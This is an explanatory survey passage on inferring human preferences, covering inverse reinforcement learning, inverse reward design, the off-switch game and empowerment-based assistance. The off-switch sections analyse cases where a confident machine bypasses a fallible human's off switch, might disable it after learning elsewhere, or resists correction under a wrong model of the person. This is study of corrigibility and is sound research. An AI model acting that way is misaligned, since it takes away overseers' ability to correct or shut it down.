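If the human knows that the machine is learning, the machine also has to decide whether she is performing the task or teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call these behaviours literal and pedagogic, and ask whether it is worse to mistake literal behaviour for pedagogic or pedagogic for literal.

In one example, a machine watches someone walk to a goal and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. Suppose it starts out 80% sure that the grass is too. If the grass is forbidden, everyone keeps to the pavement. If it is allowed, a performer takes the pavement or the grass with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

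When the machine sees someone on the pavement, what it concludes depends on which kind of person it expects. If it expects a performer, it compares $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ with 0.2, and still guesses that the grass is allowed. If it expects a teacher, it concludes that the grass is forbidden. Its chances of guessing correctly are:

| | The human teaches | The human performs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine expects teaching | 100% | 60% |
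| Machine expects performance | 80% | 80% |

Milli and Dragan prove that the two mistakes always rank this way when human and machine share a payoff. Write $U(H, M)$ for the payoff of a human and a machine, with subscript 0 for performing or expecting performance and 1 for teaching or expecting teaching. Then

$$U(H_1, M_1) \geq U(H_1, M_0) \geq U(H_0, M_0) \geq U(H_0, M_1)$$

The outer inequalities hold because each machine responds as well as possible to its model of the human. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well as a performer when paired with a machine that models the human as a performer. The teaching can be far from perfect as long as it meets this condition.

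The payoffs can also be equal. In the game with paperclips and staples, the machine gives the same responses whichever kind of human it is designed for, so mistaking one kind for the other doesn't lower the payoff. A designer can't choose which machine to build from the ranking alone, because the choice also depends on how many people teach. In the lawn example, the machine designed for people who teach does better on average if more than half of people do.

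To test this on real people, they used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants. Each person moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others were told that a learner would see their demonstration and then act on another grid, and that they would also be paid for the learner's points.

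As the proof predicts, the machine that expected teaching did significantly worse with performers than the machine that expected performance did with teachers. More surprisingly, when people were trying to teach, the machine that expected performance did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, though the difference was not significant. With simulated teachers, the machine that expected teaching had done clearly better.

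Part of the explanation is that some people who were asked to teach didn't do so in the way the teaching model describes. The performance model best described 89.7% of the performers, but the teaching model best described only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the machine that used the teaching model fell to 90%, while the other machine's accuracy hardly changed. An accuracy of 90% would still have beaten the other machine's, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

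Malik and colleagues' cooking pilot suggests the opposite, but its participants knew which robot would treat their actions as teaching. Together, the studies suggest that a machine should treat a demonstration as teaching only when people know how it will interpret them. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the demonstration as ordinary performance.

Giving the machine a better model of people may not help either. When Milli and Dragan replaced the teaching model with a mixture of teaching and performance that predicted people's actions much better, the machine's inferences did not improve. They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer goals worse. In a version of their example, nine trips come from two kinds of driver:

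| | Motorway | Valley road | Coast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried drivers | 2 trips | 1 trip | 0 trips |
| Relaxed drivers | 0 trips | 2 trips | 4 trips |

One model matches these proportions exactly. A rival model swaps the relaxed drivers' two roads, predicting that they take the valley road two thirds of the time, and makes the nine trips only a quarter as probable. Yet the rival is better at identifying who was driving, which is in doubt only for trips on the valley road. If the machine starts with equal odds, they stay equal for each valley trip under the accurate model. Under the rival, they become two to one in favour of a relaxed driver, which happens to match the actual ratio. The rival therefore gives a probability of 14.8% to the correct drivers for all nine trips, against 12.5% for the accurate model.

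The example relies on a poor prior, because relaxed drivers made twice as many trips as hurried ones. With prior odds of two to one, the accurate model would do better, by 14.8% to 12.8%. But priors about people are often guesses, so a designer can't assume that better predictions will mean better inferences.

### People who are still learning

Someone who has just moved to a city may need weeks to find out which route she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that watches such a person. The machine sees her choices but not the rewards she experiences from them. The paper considers two models of how she learns.

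If the human is a no-regret learner, her average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. When rewards are between 0 and 1, a machine that copies her previous choice has a total loss at most 1 more than hers. If she loses at most $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ mornings, the machine loses at most 11 over the first 100. By the same bound on her loss, a machine with only a fixed record of $T$ mornings can pick one at random and repeat that morning's choice forever, with an expected loss of at most $1/\sqrt{T}$ a morning. That is about 0.22 with 20 recorded mornings and 0.1 with 100. For tasks with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace the extra 1 with the number of states, though they give only a sentence of argument for this.

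But her choices may not reveal her reward function. Suppose she takes the quick route from the first morning onwards. She has no regret whether the routes are equally good or the quick route is worth 1 and the scenic route 0. Any single guess about her rewards must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one case, so no method can guarantee that its average error shrinks. A machine that learns only her best action cannot predict what she would do if that route closed.

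A Boltzmann learner estimates each reward and makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimates. These estimates become accurate over time. Her mistakes provide information about the options she likes less. The table separates proved results from conjectures.

| What the machine tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Proved possible | Conjectured possible |
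| Choice probabilities she would have once she knew her rewards | Proved impossible | Conjectured possible |
| Size of the rewards, or of the action values if there are several states | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

The proof for the Boltzmann learner uses a simple method. The machine counts how often she has taken each action, takes logarithms and divides by $\beta$, which it must know. This gives the rewards up to a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, once she has tried every action, the error in any reward after $n$ mornings is at most

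$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|A|n/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{f(n)}{\kappa n}$$

The first term comes from the limited number of choices. The second comes from her own learning, where $f(n)$ bounds the sum of the errors in her estimates so far. Both terms contain $\kappa$, the smallest probability of any action, whether in the record or under her true rewards, so options she rarely takes are hard to value.

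The early mornings bias the estimate towards indifference. Suppose the quick route is worth 1 more to her than the scenic one and $\beta = 1$, but for the first ten mornings she thinks they are equally good. She takes the quick route on 50% of those mornings and on 73% of the next ten. The average is about 62%, so the machine infers a difference of 0.47 instead of 1. If the machine knew when she had finished learning, it could remove this error by leaving out the first ten mornings, but that would halve the data.

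The guarantee is weak for a fixed number of demonstrations. Even if this commuter knew her preferences from the start, the formula would require about 5,800 mornings to estimate each reward to within 0.5 of its true value with 95% probability. This is a worst-case bound, so the method may do much better in practice.

With a single state, the bound on rewards partly answers the open question about the best action. If every estimated reward is within $e$ of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most $2e$ worse than the best one. The conjecture is stronger because its bound doesn't grow as the person's rarest choice becomes rarer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state that a guarantee on choice probabilities would give one of the same order for the best action, but their proof supports only a slower rate, where a total error of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the probabilities would give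 a total loss of order $T^{3/4}$.

They acknowledge that the Boltzmann learner is an unrealistic model of limited rationality, because even after she finishes learning, she must know the exact value of every action to make mistakes in the right proportions.

### Demonstrators who never get it right

A machine may also be able to learn from several people, none of whom does the task well. In a related approach, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, 2024) assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that the machine knows a limit on how much worse each of the others performs. They give the example of a racing team that records its professionals, test drivers and junior drivers.

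These limits show how much worse an alternative can be, which a perfect demonstrator's choices never reveal. Suppose an expert always takes the quick route, and a junior driver with the same goals always takes the scenic one and loses at most 0.3 a trip. The quick route is then at least as good as the scenic one, and better by at most 0.3. A junior driver who copied the expert would add nothing, and neither would one whose limit was so loose that any reward satisfied it. The most useful demonstrators behave differently from the expert but do almost as well. Their information narrows the set of possible rewards, but Poiani and colleagues show that estimating this smaller set is statistically harder than estimating the set for a single expert.

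Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. Their method keeps only the reward functions under which each demonstrator's loss stays within that demonstrator's limit. As long as the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator can rule out wrong reward functions but never the true one.

Suppose one driver splits her trips evenly between the valley road and the quick route, and another splits hers evenly between the valley road and the scenic route. The three routes' rewards are never negative and add up to 1, and each driver loses at most 0.5 a trip compared with taking the best route. If only the valley road has any reward, each driver loses exactly 0.5, which is within the limit. If only the quick route has any reward, the driver who never takes it loses 1, so that reward is ruled out.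 A reward for only the scenic route is ruled out for the same reason. Less extreme errors are still allowed, such as a reward of 0.6 for the quick route and 0.2 for each of the others.

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the truly optimal policy is close to optimal for the remaining rewards. One is that some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is nearly optimal and their limits are small. The other is that every seriously wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit, though no demonstrator needs to be near-optimal. This second condition is strong because the limits must be nearly exact as well as correct.

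The tests of the method used a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 hidden shortcuts. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, and the machine saw 100 trips by each demonstrator. The score was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the average behaviour of people who all missed most of the shortcuts.

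A reward that rates all behaviour equally would get a perfect score of zero. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues take the rewards that pass and choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy that the designer assumes to be poor. The score still doesn't measure how well a machine would do by planning with the learned reward.

In a test with a small language model, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned model preferred the optimal answer to one with at most one mistake in 75.2% of comparisons, up from 63.7% with a single demonstrator. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

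All of this depends on knowing roughly how badly each person does, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Given that the commuter who always takes the quick route loses at most 0.5 a morning, the machine can rule out the possibility that she is the minimiser, who loses 1. The machine cannot infer this limit from her behaviour. When nobody knows the limit, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose one and tightening it while checking the results, but they leave a more principled method to later work.

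### Beliefs as well as preferences

A person can also choose badly because she is wrong about the world. Suppose the quick route is worth 2 to the commuter when it is open and 0 when it is blocked, the other route is always worth 1, and she wrongly believes that roadworks block the quick route half the time. She expects 1 from either route, so if she is Boltzmann-rational, she takes each on half of her mornings. So does a commuter who knows that the road is open and values both routes at 1. If the machine always takes the quick route, the mistaken commuter gets 2 every morning instead of an average of 1.5, while the second commuter still gets 1.

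Economists who study choices over time face the same difficulty. Rawat and Rust explain that rewards, beliefs and the discount factor cannot all be inferred from behaviour without further restrictions. In the choice between home and office, a complete record gives two numbers, her probabilities of choosing the office when she is at home and when she is at the office. The nine unknowns are four rewards, four probabilities for where she thinks each choice leads, and a discount factor.

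Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happens. A machine that made this assumption would conclude that the mistaken commuter is indifferent between the routes. Rawat and Rust point out that methods for inferring rewards directly from recorded transitions make the same assumption, even without an explicit model of beliefs.

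An observer who already knows a person's rewards can instead infer their beliefs from their behavior. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer from the directions of players' serves how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed. They attribute the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Tennis suits this approach because, unlike commuting, it has rules that define winning.

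Cognitive scientists have built models that infer beliefs and desires together, treating people as planners who may act on false beliefs. Hoiles and colleagues assume instead that paying attention takes effort, and infer both the amount of effort and the reward from how people comment on YouTube. Each of these models still assumes a particular way that people plan. Rawat and Rust conclude that relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether their poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to find the best action.

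Testing such models on new behaviour helps only partly. Rawat and Rust cite economic models, fitted to the control group of a field experiment, that accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. This is good evidence that a model can predict how people respond to a change, but weaker evidence about what is good for them, because someone minimising the opposite reward would have behaved in the same way.

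Changing what a person knows can separate beliefs from preferences more directly. Suppose the radio announces that the quick route is open. At $\beta = 1$, the mistaken commuter's share of quick trips rises from 50% to 73%, while the commuter who already knew stays at 50%. This works only if the commuter believes the announcement and the machine is still observing her when she hears it.

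## How should the machine act when the demonstrations end and doubt remains?

Once the machine stops watching the commuter, it has to act with whatever doubt remains about the commuter's preferences. If it can get no more evidence, planning with the mean reward gives the highest expected total reward, but the mean doesn't show how much the possible rewards differ.

Suppose the machine that watched only in July now has to drive her through snow. It assigns a 60% probability that she values the quick route at 2 in all weather, and a 40% probability that she fears ice and values it at 0 in snow. The quick route's mean value is 1.2 and the scenic route's value is 1, so the machine takes the quick route. It would do the same if the quick route were certain to be worth 1.2.

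Averaging would be right if the rewards already reflected how much she minds a bad outcome and the 60% were based on evidence. But July's record contains no evidence about snow, so the 60% is only the machine's prior. If its designer never thought of ice, the types it considers may not include someone who fears ice.

### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied this problem for rewards that people write by hand. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. There is no lava where she tests the robot, so she forgets to penalise driving into lava. A robot that optimises her reward as written may later do so.

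Their remedy is to treat the reward that Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let $w^*$ be Alice's true weights and $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the feature totals that a robot can expect to collect in the training environment if it plans with $\tilde w$. Then the likelihood is

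$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)$$

This is Boltzmann choice again, except that Alice chooses a reward function instead of a route, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

The denominator $Z(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of rewards or replace the sum with one over all paths in the training environment. The second approximation treats the written reward as $\beta$ imaginary demonstrations with average feature totals of $\tilde\phi$ and applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to them. A better designer has a larger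 $\beta$, so their written reward counts as more demonstrations.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever Alice writes. The formula therefore multiplies the lava weight by zero wherever it appears, and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior (if the prior treats the weights as independent). The robot learns nothing about lava, just as the commuter's machine learns nothing about snow from recordings made in July.

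### Planning for the worst case

If the robot now planned with the posterior mean, it would throw this information away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ from the posterior and choose the path that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \min_i\; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Suppose the sampled reward values for a cell of lava are −5, 0 and 5. The direct path crosses one such cell, and a detour around it lowers the total reward by 1. The lava's average reward is 0, so a robot that plans with the mean takes the direct path. A cautious robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because it would rather lose 1 than risk losing 5.

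The worst case depends on absolute levels of reward, which behaviour doesn't reveal. Suppose one candidate reward function gives two routes 10 and 9, and another gives them 1 and 2. The worst cases are 1 for the first route and 2 for the second, so a cautious machine takes the second. Adding 20 to both values in the second candidate wouldn't change anyone's behaviour, but the worst cases would become 10 and 9, and the machine would take the first route. The designer therefore has to fix a reference point. In a preliminary comparison, assigning zero reward to the average features of the training environment worked best, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

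They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it once for the whole path. Using one worst case per path requires a single sampled reward function that gives a low reward to every dangerous terrain, and a small sample may not include such a function.

The main experiment used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector, and each terrain produced noisy readings of 50 numbers. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers turned this into a reward for raw readings by fitting a line to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. The examples included no lava, so the fitted reward gave it an arbitrary value. A robot that planned cautiously with the posterior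 entered lava on a smaller share of runs than one that took the reward literally. The task was much harder for every method when the robot first had to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could easily mistake some of the lava for a target.

In a further test, one sensor registered lava as a target and another registered it as grass, although the two had agreed throughout training. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

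These results show that the method can make a robot cautious about things the designer forgot, but not how much that caution hinders the robot. The researchers measured only how often it touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead reduces the robot's doubt about the reward. The designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot treats all of them as evidence about one true reward. This helps with lava only if at least one of the environments contains some.

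### Letting the human decide

A person could often settle the machine's doubt at once. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine does better by letting the person do so. The machine is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, who knows $U$, while the machine has only a belief about it. The machine can act immediately, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

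A human who never makes mistakes allows the action exactly when it is good for her, so waiting is worth the expected value of $\max(U, 0)$. Without her, the machine can only choose between acting and switching off on the basis of its average. The gain from deferring is therefore

$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine believes that $U$ could have either sign. It is a case of the general rule that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average.

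Suppose $U$ is either +10 or −20, and the machine is 90% confident that it is +10. Acting is worth $9 - 2 = 7$ on average. Deferring is worth 9, which is 2 more, because the human blocks the action when it would be harmful. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, so the gain from deferring is only 0.2.

The rule about planning with the mean reward assumes that the machine can learn nothing more. It doesn't apply here because the machine can learn something about $U$ from the human's decision. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than both of the other options.

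### A human who can be wrong

The switch is less useful when the human may misuse it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They model a fallible adult with Boltzmann choice. If the machine's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from deferring becomes

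$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss. It is large when the machine is unsure and her decisions respond strongly to $U$.

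Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that bell-curve beliefs and Boltzmann errors are often unnatural assumptions, and that an analysis with an irrational player isn't fully game-theoretic. In their version, the human chooses correctly with some probability, and otherwise acts like a rational person with the opposite goal. The machine's belief about $U$ can have any shape. It needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that she judges it correctly in each case. (The printed theorem uses the probability of a correct judgement in one place where the proof has the probability of a mistake. The proof's version is the right one.)

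If the human decides wrongly 5% of the time and the machine is 99% confident of +10, deferring is worth

$$0.99 \times 0.95 \times 10 \;-\; 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 20 = 9.395$$

Acting is worth 9.7, so the machine now does better to bypass her. Deferring would lose it 0.495 on average from good actions she blocks by mistake, and save it only 0.19 from bad actions she blocks correctly. With Boltzmann errors at $\beta = 0.3$, she would also block a good action about 5% of the time, but almost never allow the bad one. Deferring would then be worth 9.43, still less than 9.7.

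### Why more demonstrations weaken the switch

The demonstrations make the machine confident. Suppose it starts with even odds between +10 and −20, and each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of +10 by $e$, as a quick trip did for type 1 at $\beta = 1$.

| Demonstrations | Probability of +10 | Gain from deferring to a flawless human | Gain if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 4.25 |
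| 2 | 88% | 2.38 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.36 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.13 | −0.37 |

After the fourth demonstration, the machine expects to do better without her. The tipping point is a confidence of about 97.4%.

If the machine's probabilities are right, this is good for her on average, but it goes badly when the machine's model of her is wrong. The commuter who kept missing her turning when tired left a Boltzmann machine with odds of $e^4$ in favour of the wrong route, the same odds as after the fourth demonstration in the table. That machine would be mistaken about her goal and confident enough to overrule her attempts to correct it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's similar warning that an agent with a wrong prior about the human's rationality or values can resist correction even within the cooperative framework meant to prevent this.

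In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it more uncertain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered that value, and the loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. If another source were available, a machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

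Some proposals try to keep the off switch working without relying on the machine's doubt about the goal. *The Veto Variable* describes Thornley's proposal, in which the machine has incomplete preferences and is neutral between running for longer and shorter times. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the human sends a shutdown instruction together with her preferences. One requirement is that preferences about outcomes and preferences about shutdown do not depend on each other.

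### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. But the commuter may know what she wants while only the machine knows which roads have ice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases, even when the human is perfectly rational and the machine shares her goal, they can do better if the machine sometimes bypasses the switch.

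In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the machine knows whether the code it has received is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
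|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human has to decide without knowing whether it has legacy or modern code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees, and the expected payoff is 1. The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. However, in one case out of four the machine runs code that anyone who knew both the version and the code type would have stopped.

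Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the machine's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the human's observations add nothing to what the machine already knows. Between these extremes, telling the human more, or the machine less, can counterintuitively make the best joint policy defer less often. Letting them exchange short messages can have the same effect, although it never lowers their expected total payoff. These results assume a single decision and no penalty for using the human's attention.

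### A machine that learns preferences before it decides

None of these games includes the learning phase that produced the machine's beliefs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add one in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. They criticise the 2017 version because its machine never learns the human's preferences, and because it is implausible that an irrational human would try to do as badly as possible. In their game, the human first sends a set of comparisons, such as that she prefers a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The machine uses these to estimate her utility for every recipe and how uncertain each estimate is. It then proposes a new recipe and chooses between making it, doing nothing and asking her.

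The earlier conclusions mostly hold. An uncertain machine should always defer to a rational human, and a machine with no uncertainty should never defer to a human who makes mistakes. If the machine is uncertain and the human makes mistakes, whether it should defer depends on how uncertain it is and how large her mistakes are. Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for communication. A machine with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it would incur the penalty without learning anything.

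In a simulation of 1,000 random utility functions, with 30 noisy comparisons from each, a machine that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Three others kept an exact or approximate probability distribution over utility functions, and they made similar decisions to one another. The first machine had the same evidence as the others but no way to represent its doubt.

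A machine that treats the single set of weights from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as certain would never defer to a fallible person. A machine using Ramachandran and Amir's method can use just the posterior mean if nobody will be there to ask, but if a person can still step in, it needs the whole posterior distribution to judge when her decision is worth waiting for.

### Minimising the worst regret

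When nobody is available, a machine can choose the policy with the smallest possible regret in the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli propose this for a machine that has only a feasible set $\mathcal{R}$, with no probabilities over the rewards in it. If $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$, the machine picks

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

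For planning, the loss is the regret, which compares two totals under the same reward. Adding a constant to that reward therefore doesn't change the loss. This avoids the reference-point problem in Lavaland.

It can also lead to the opposite decision. Suppose a cell of lava may be worth anything from −5 to 5, and the detour still has a reward of −1. If lava is worth −5, crossing it leaves the robot 4 worse off than the detour. If lava is worth 5, the detour leaves it 6 worse off than crossing. A robot that must pick one path will cross, because crossing has the smaller worst-case regret. If it can randomise, it will cross 60% of the time, which limits the expected regret to 2.4. The rule treats a missed gain as being as bad as a loss of the same size. If the designer knew that lava could never be worth more than 1, the detour's worst regret would be 2, and a robot that must pick one path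 would take it. The data can't supply that limit, so the robot's choice depends on the designer's assumptions.

Lazzati and Metelli also use the worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are. In their illustration, a driver on a road passes balls, squares and triangles, whose true values to her are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The machine has to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. It has six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons between ways of driving. Among the rewards that fit all six, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The machine chooses the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82. The correct answer is 0.39. If the machine had picked an arbitrary reward from the set, it could have been off by as much as 1.64.

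The measure is useful here mainly as a warning. The range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the feedback doesn't establish which way of driving she prefers. The guarantee also holds only if the true reward is in the set, and one piece of mistaken feedback could exclude it. The algorithm Lazzati and Metelli tested only compares two given policies and doesn't plan a new one.

### Continuing to learn

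Alternatively, the human can stay available after deployment begins, so that one answer may be useful many times. In the snow example, the quick route has an expected value of 1.2. If the machine learned her type before choosing a route, the expected value would be $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$. Asking her is therefore worth 0.4 on a single snowy morning, but 4 over a year with ten of them. If answering meant a loss of 0.5 for her, a machine that considered only today's drive would not ask, although the answer would be worth eight times that over the year.

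*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of such questions. At each step the designer chooses among several reward functions, and the machine updates its posterior and selects the next question to be as informative as possible. Because the comparisons can also involve poor behaviour, they provide information that a demonstration of the best behaviour would not. The method substantially outperformed ordinary inverse reward design in test environments. The machine could infer a true reward that was not linear, even though the designer saw only simple linear rewards.

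This supports asking more questions before the machine meets new environments, but only indirectly supports learning on the job. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant is a closer example of that, since it works out what the player wants while helping to build it. Garber and colleagues cite an argument by Shah and colleagues that combining learning and acting in one policy lets a machine ask questions when the answers matter.

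The main drawback of asking is that it takes up the person's time. Someone has to notice each question, understand it and answer it correctly for as long as the machine is in use. If she wanted an apprentice so that she could stop paying attention, she loses part of that benefit. The machine also has to detect when it needs to ask. If its list of types includes nobody who fears ice, it will have no reason to ask about snow.

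### Helping without inferring a goal

A machine might also help someone without inferring what she wants. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the machine tries to increase her empowerment, which is how much her actions affect the future. The paper measures empowerment as the mutual information between her current action and the state a random number of steps later, or how much knowing the action helps to predict that state.

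Suppose a person at a junction in a corridor chooses left or right with equal probability. If the two turnings lead to different rooms, her choice determines where she ends up, and the mutual information between her choice and her location is 1 bit. If boxes block the left turning and she ends up in the right-hand room either way, the mutual information is 0. A machine that maximises her empowerment would clear the boxes without needing to know which room she wanted.

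To estimate empowerment, the machine learns two predictors of future states, one that uses the human's action and one that doesn't. Its reward is the difference between the two predictors' scores. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find which of its own actions make this difference large, now and later.

There is a theorem linking empowerment to reward. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the human's empowerment and $J$ is her expected reward averaged over all the goals she might have, then for a sufficiently patient machine

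$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward if the human is Boltzmann-rational, she can reach every state, and her possible goals are spread evenly over the states. Because the guarantee is an average over goals, it may not hold for a particular commuter with an unusual goal.

One experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The simulated human imitated recorded play. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

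| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in all three. But the method that inferred rewards was a weak baseline, barely beating random actions in one kitchen and doing much worse than random in another. The results show that a machine can be useful without a model of the person's goal, but they aren't good evidence that such a model wouldn't help. No real people took part.

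Keeping someone's options open can also conflict with what she wants. The paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits their choice of holidays. An assistant that only maximised their options would try to stop them from having the child.

For an apprentice the difficulty is more basic, because empowerment depends on the human's actions. In a kitchen shared by two players, the machine can observe the human's actions and increase their effect. In a deployment phase where the commuter only sits in the back of the car, nothing she does affects the route, so her empowerment is zero on either road. The machine could raise it only by letting her drive again.
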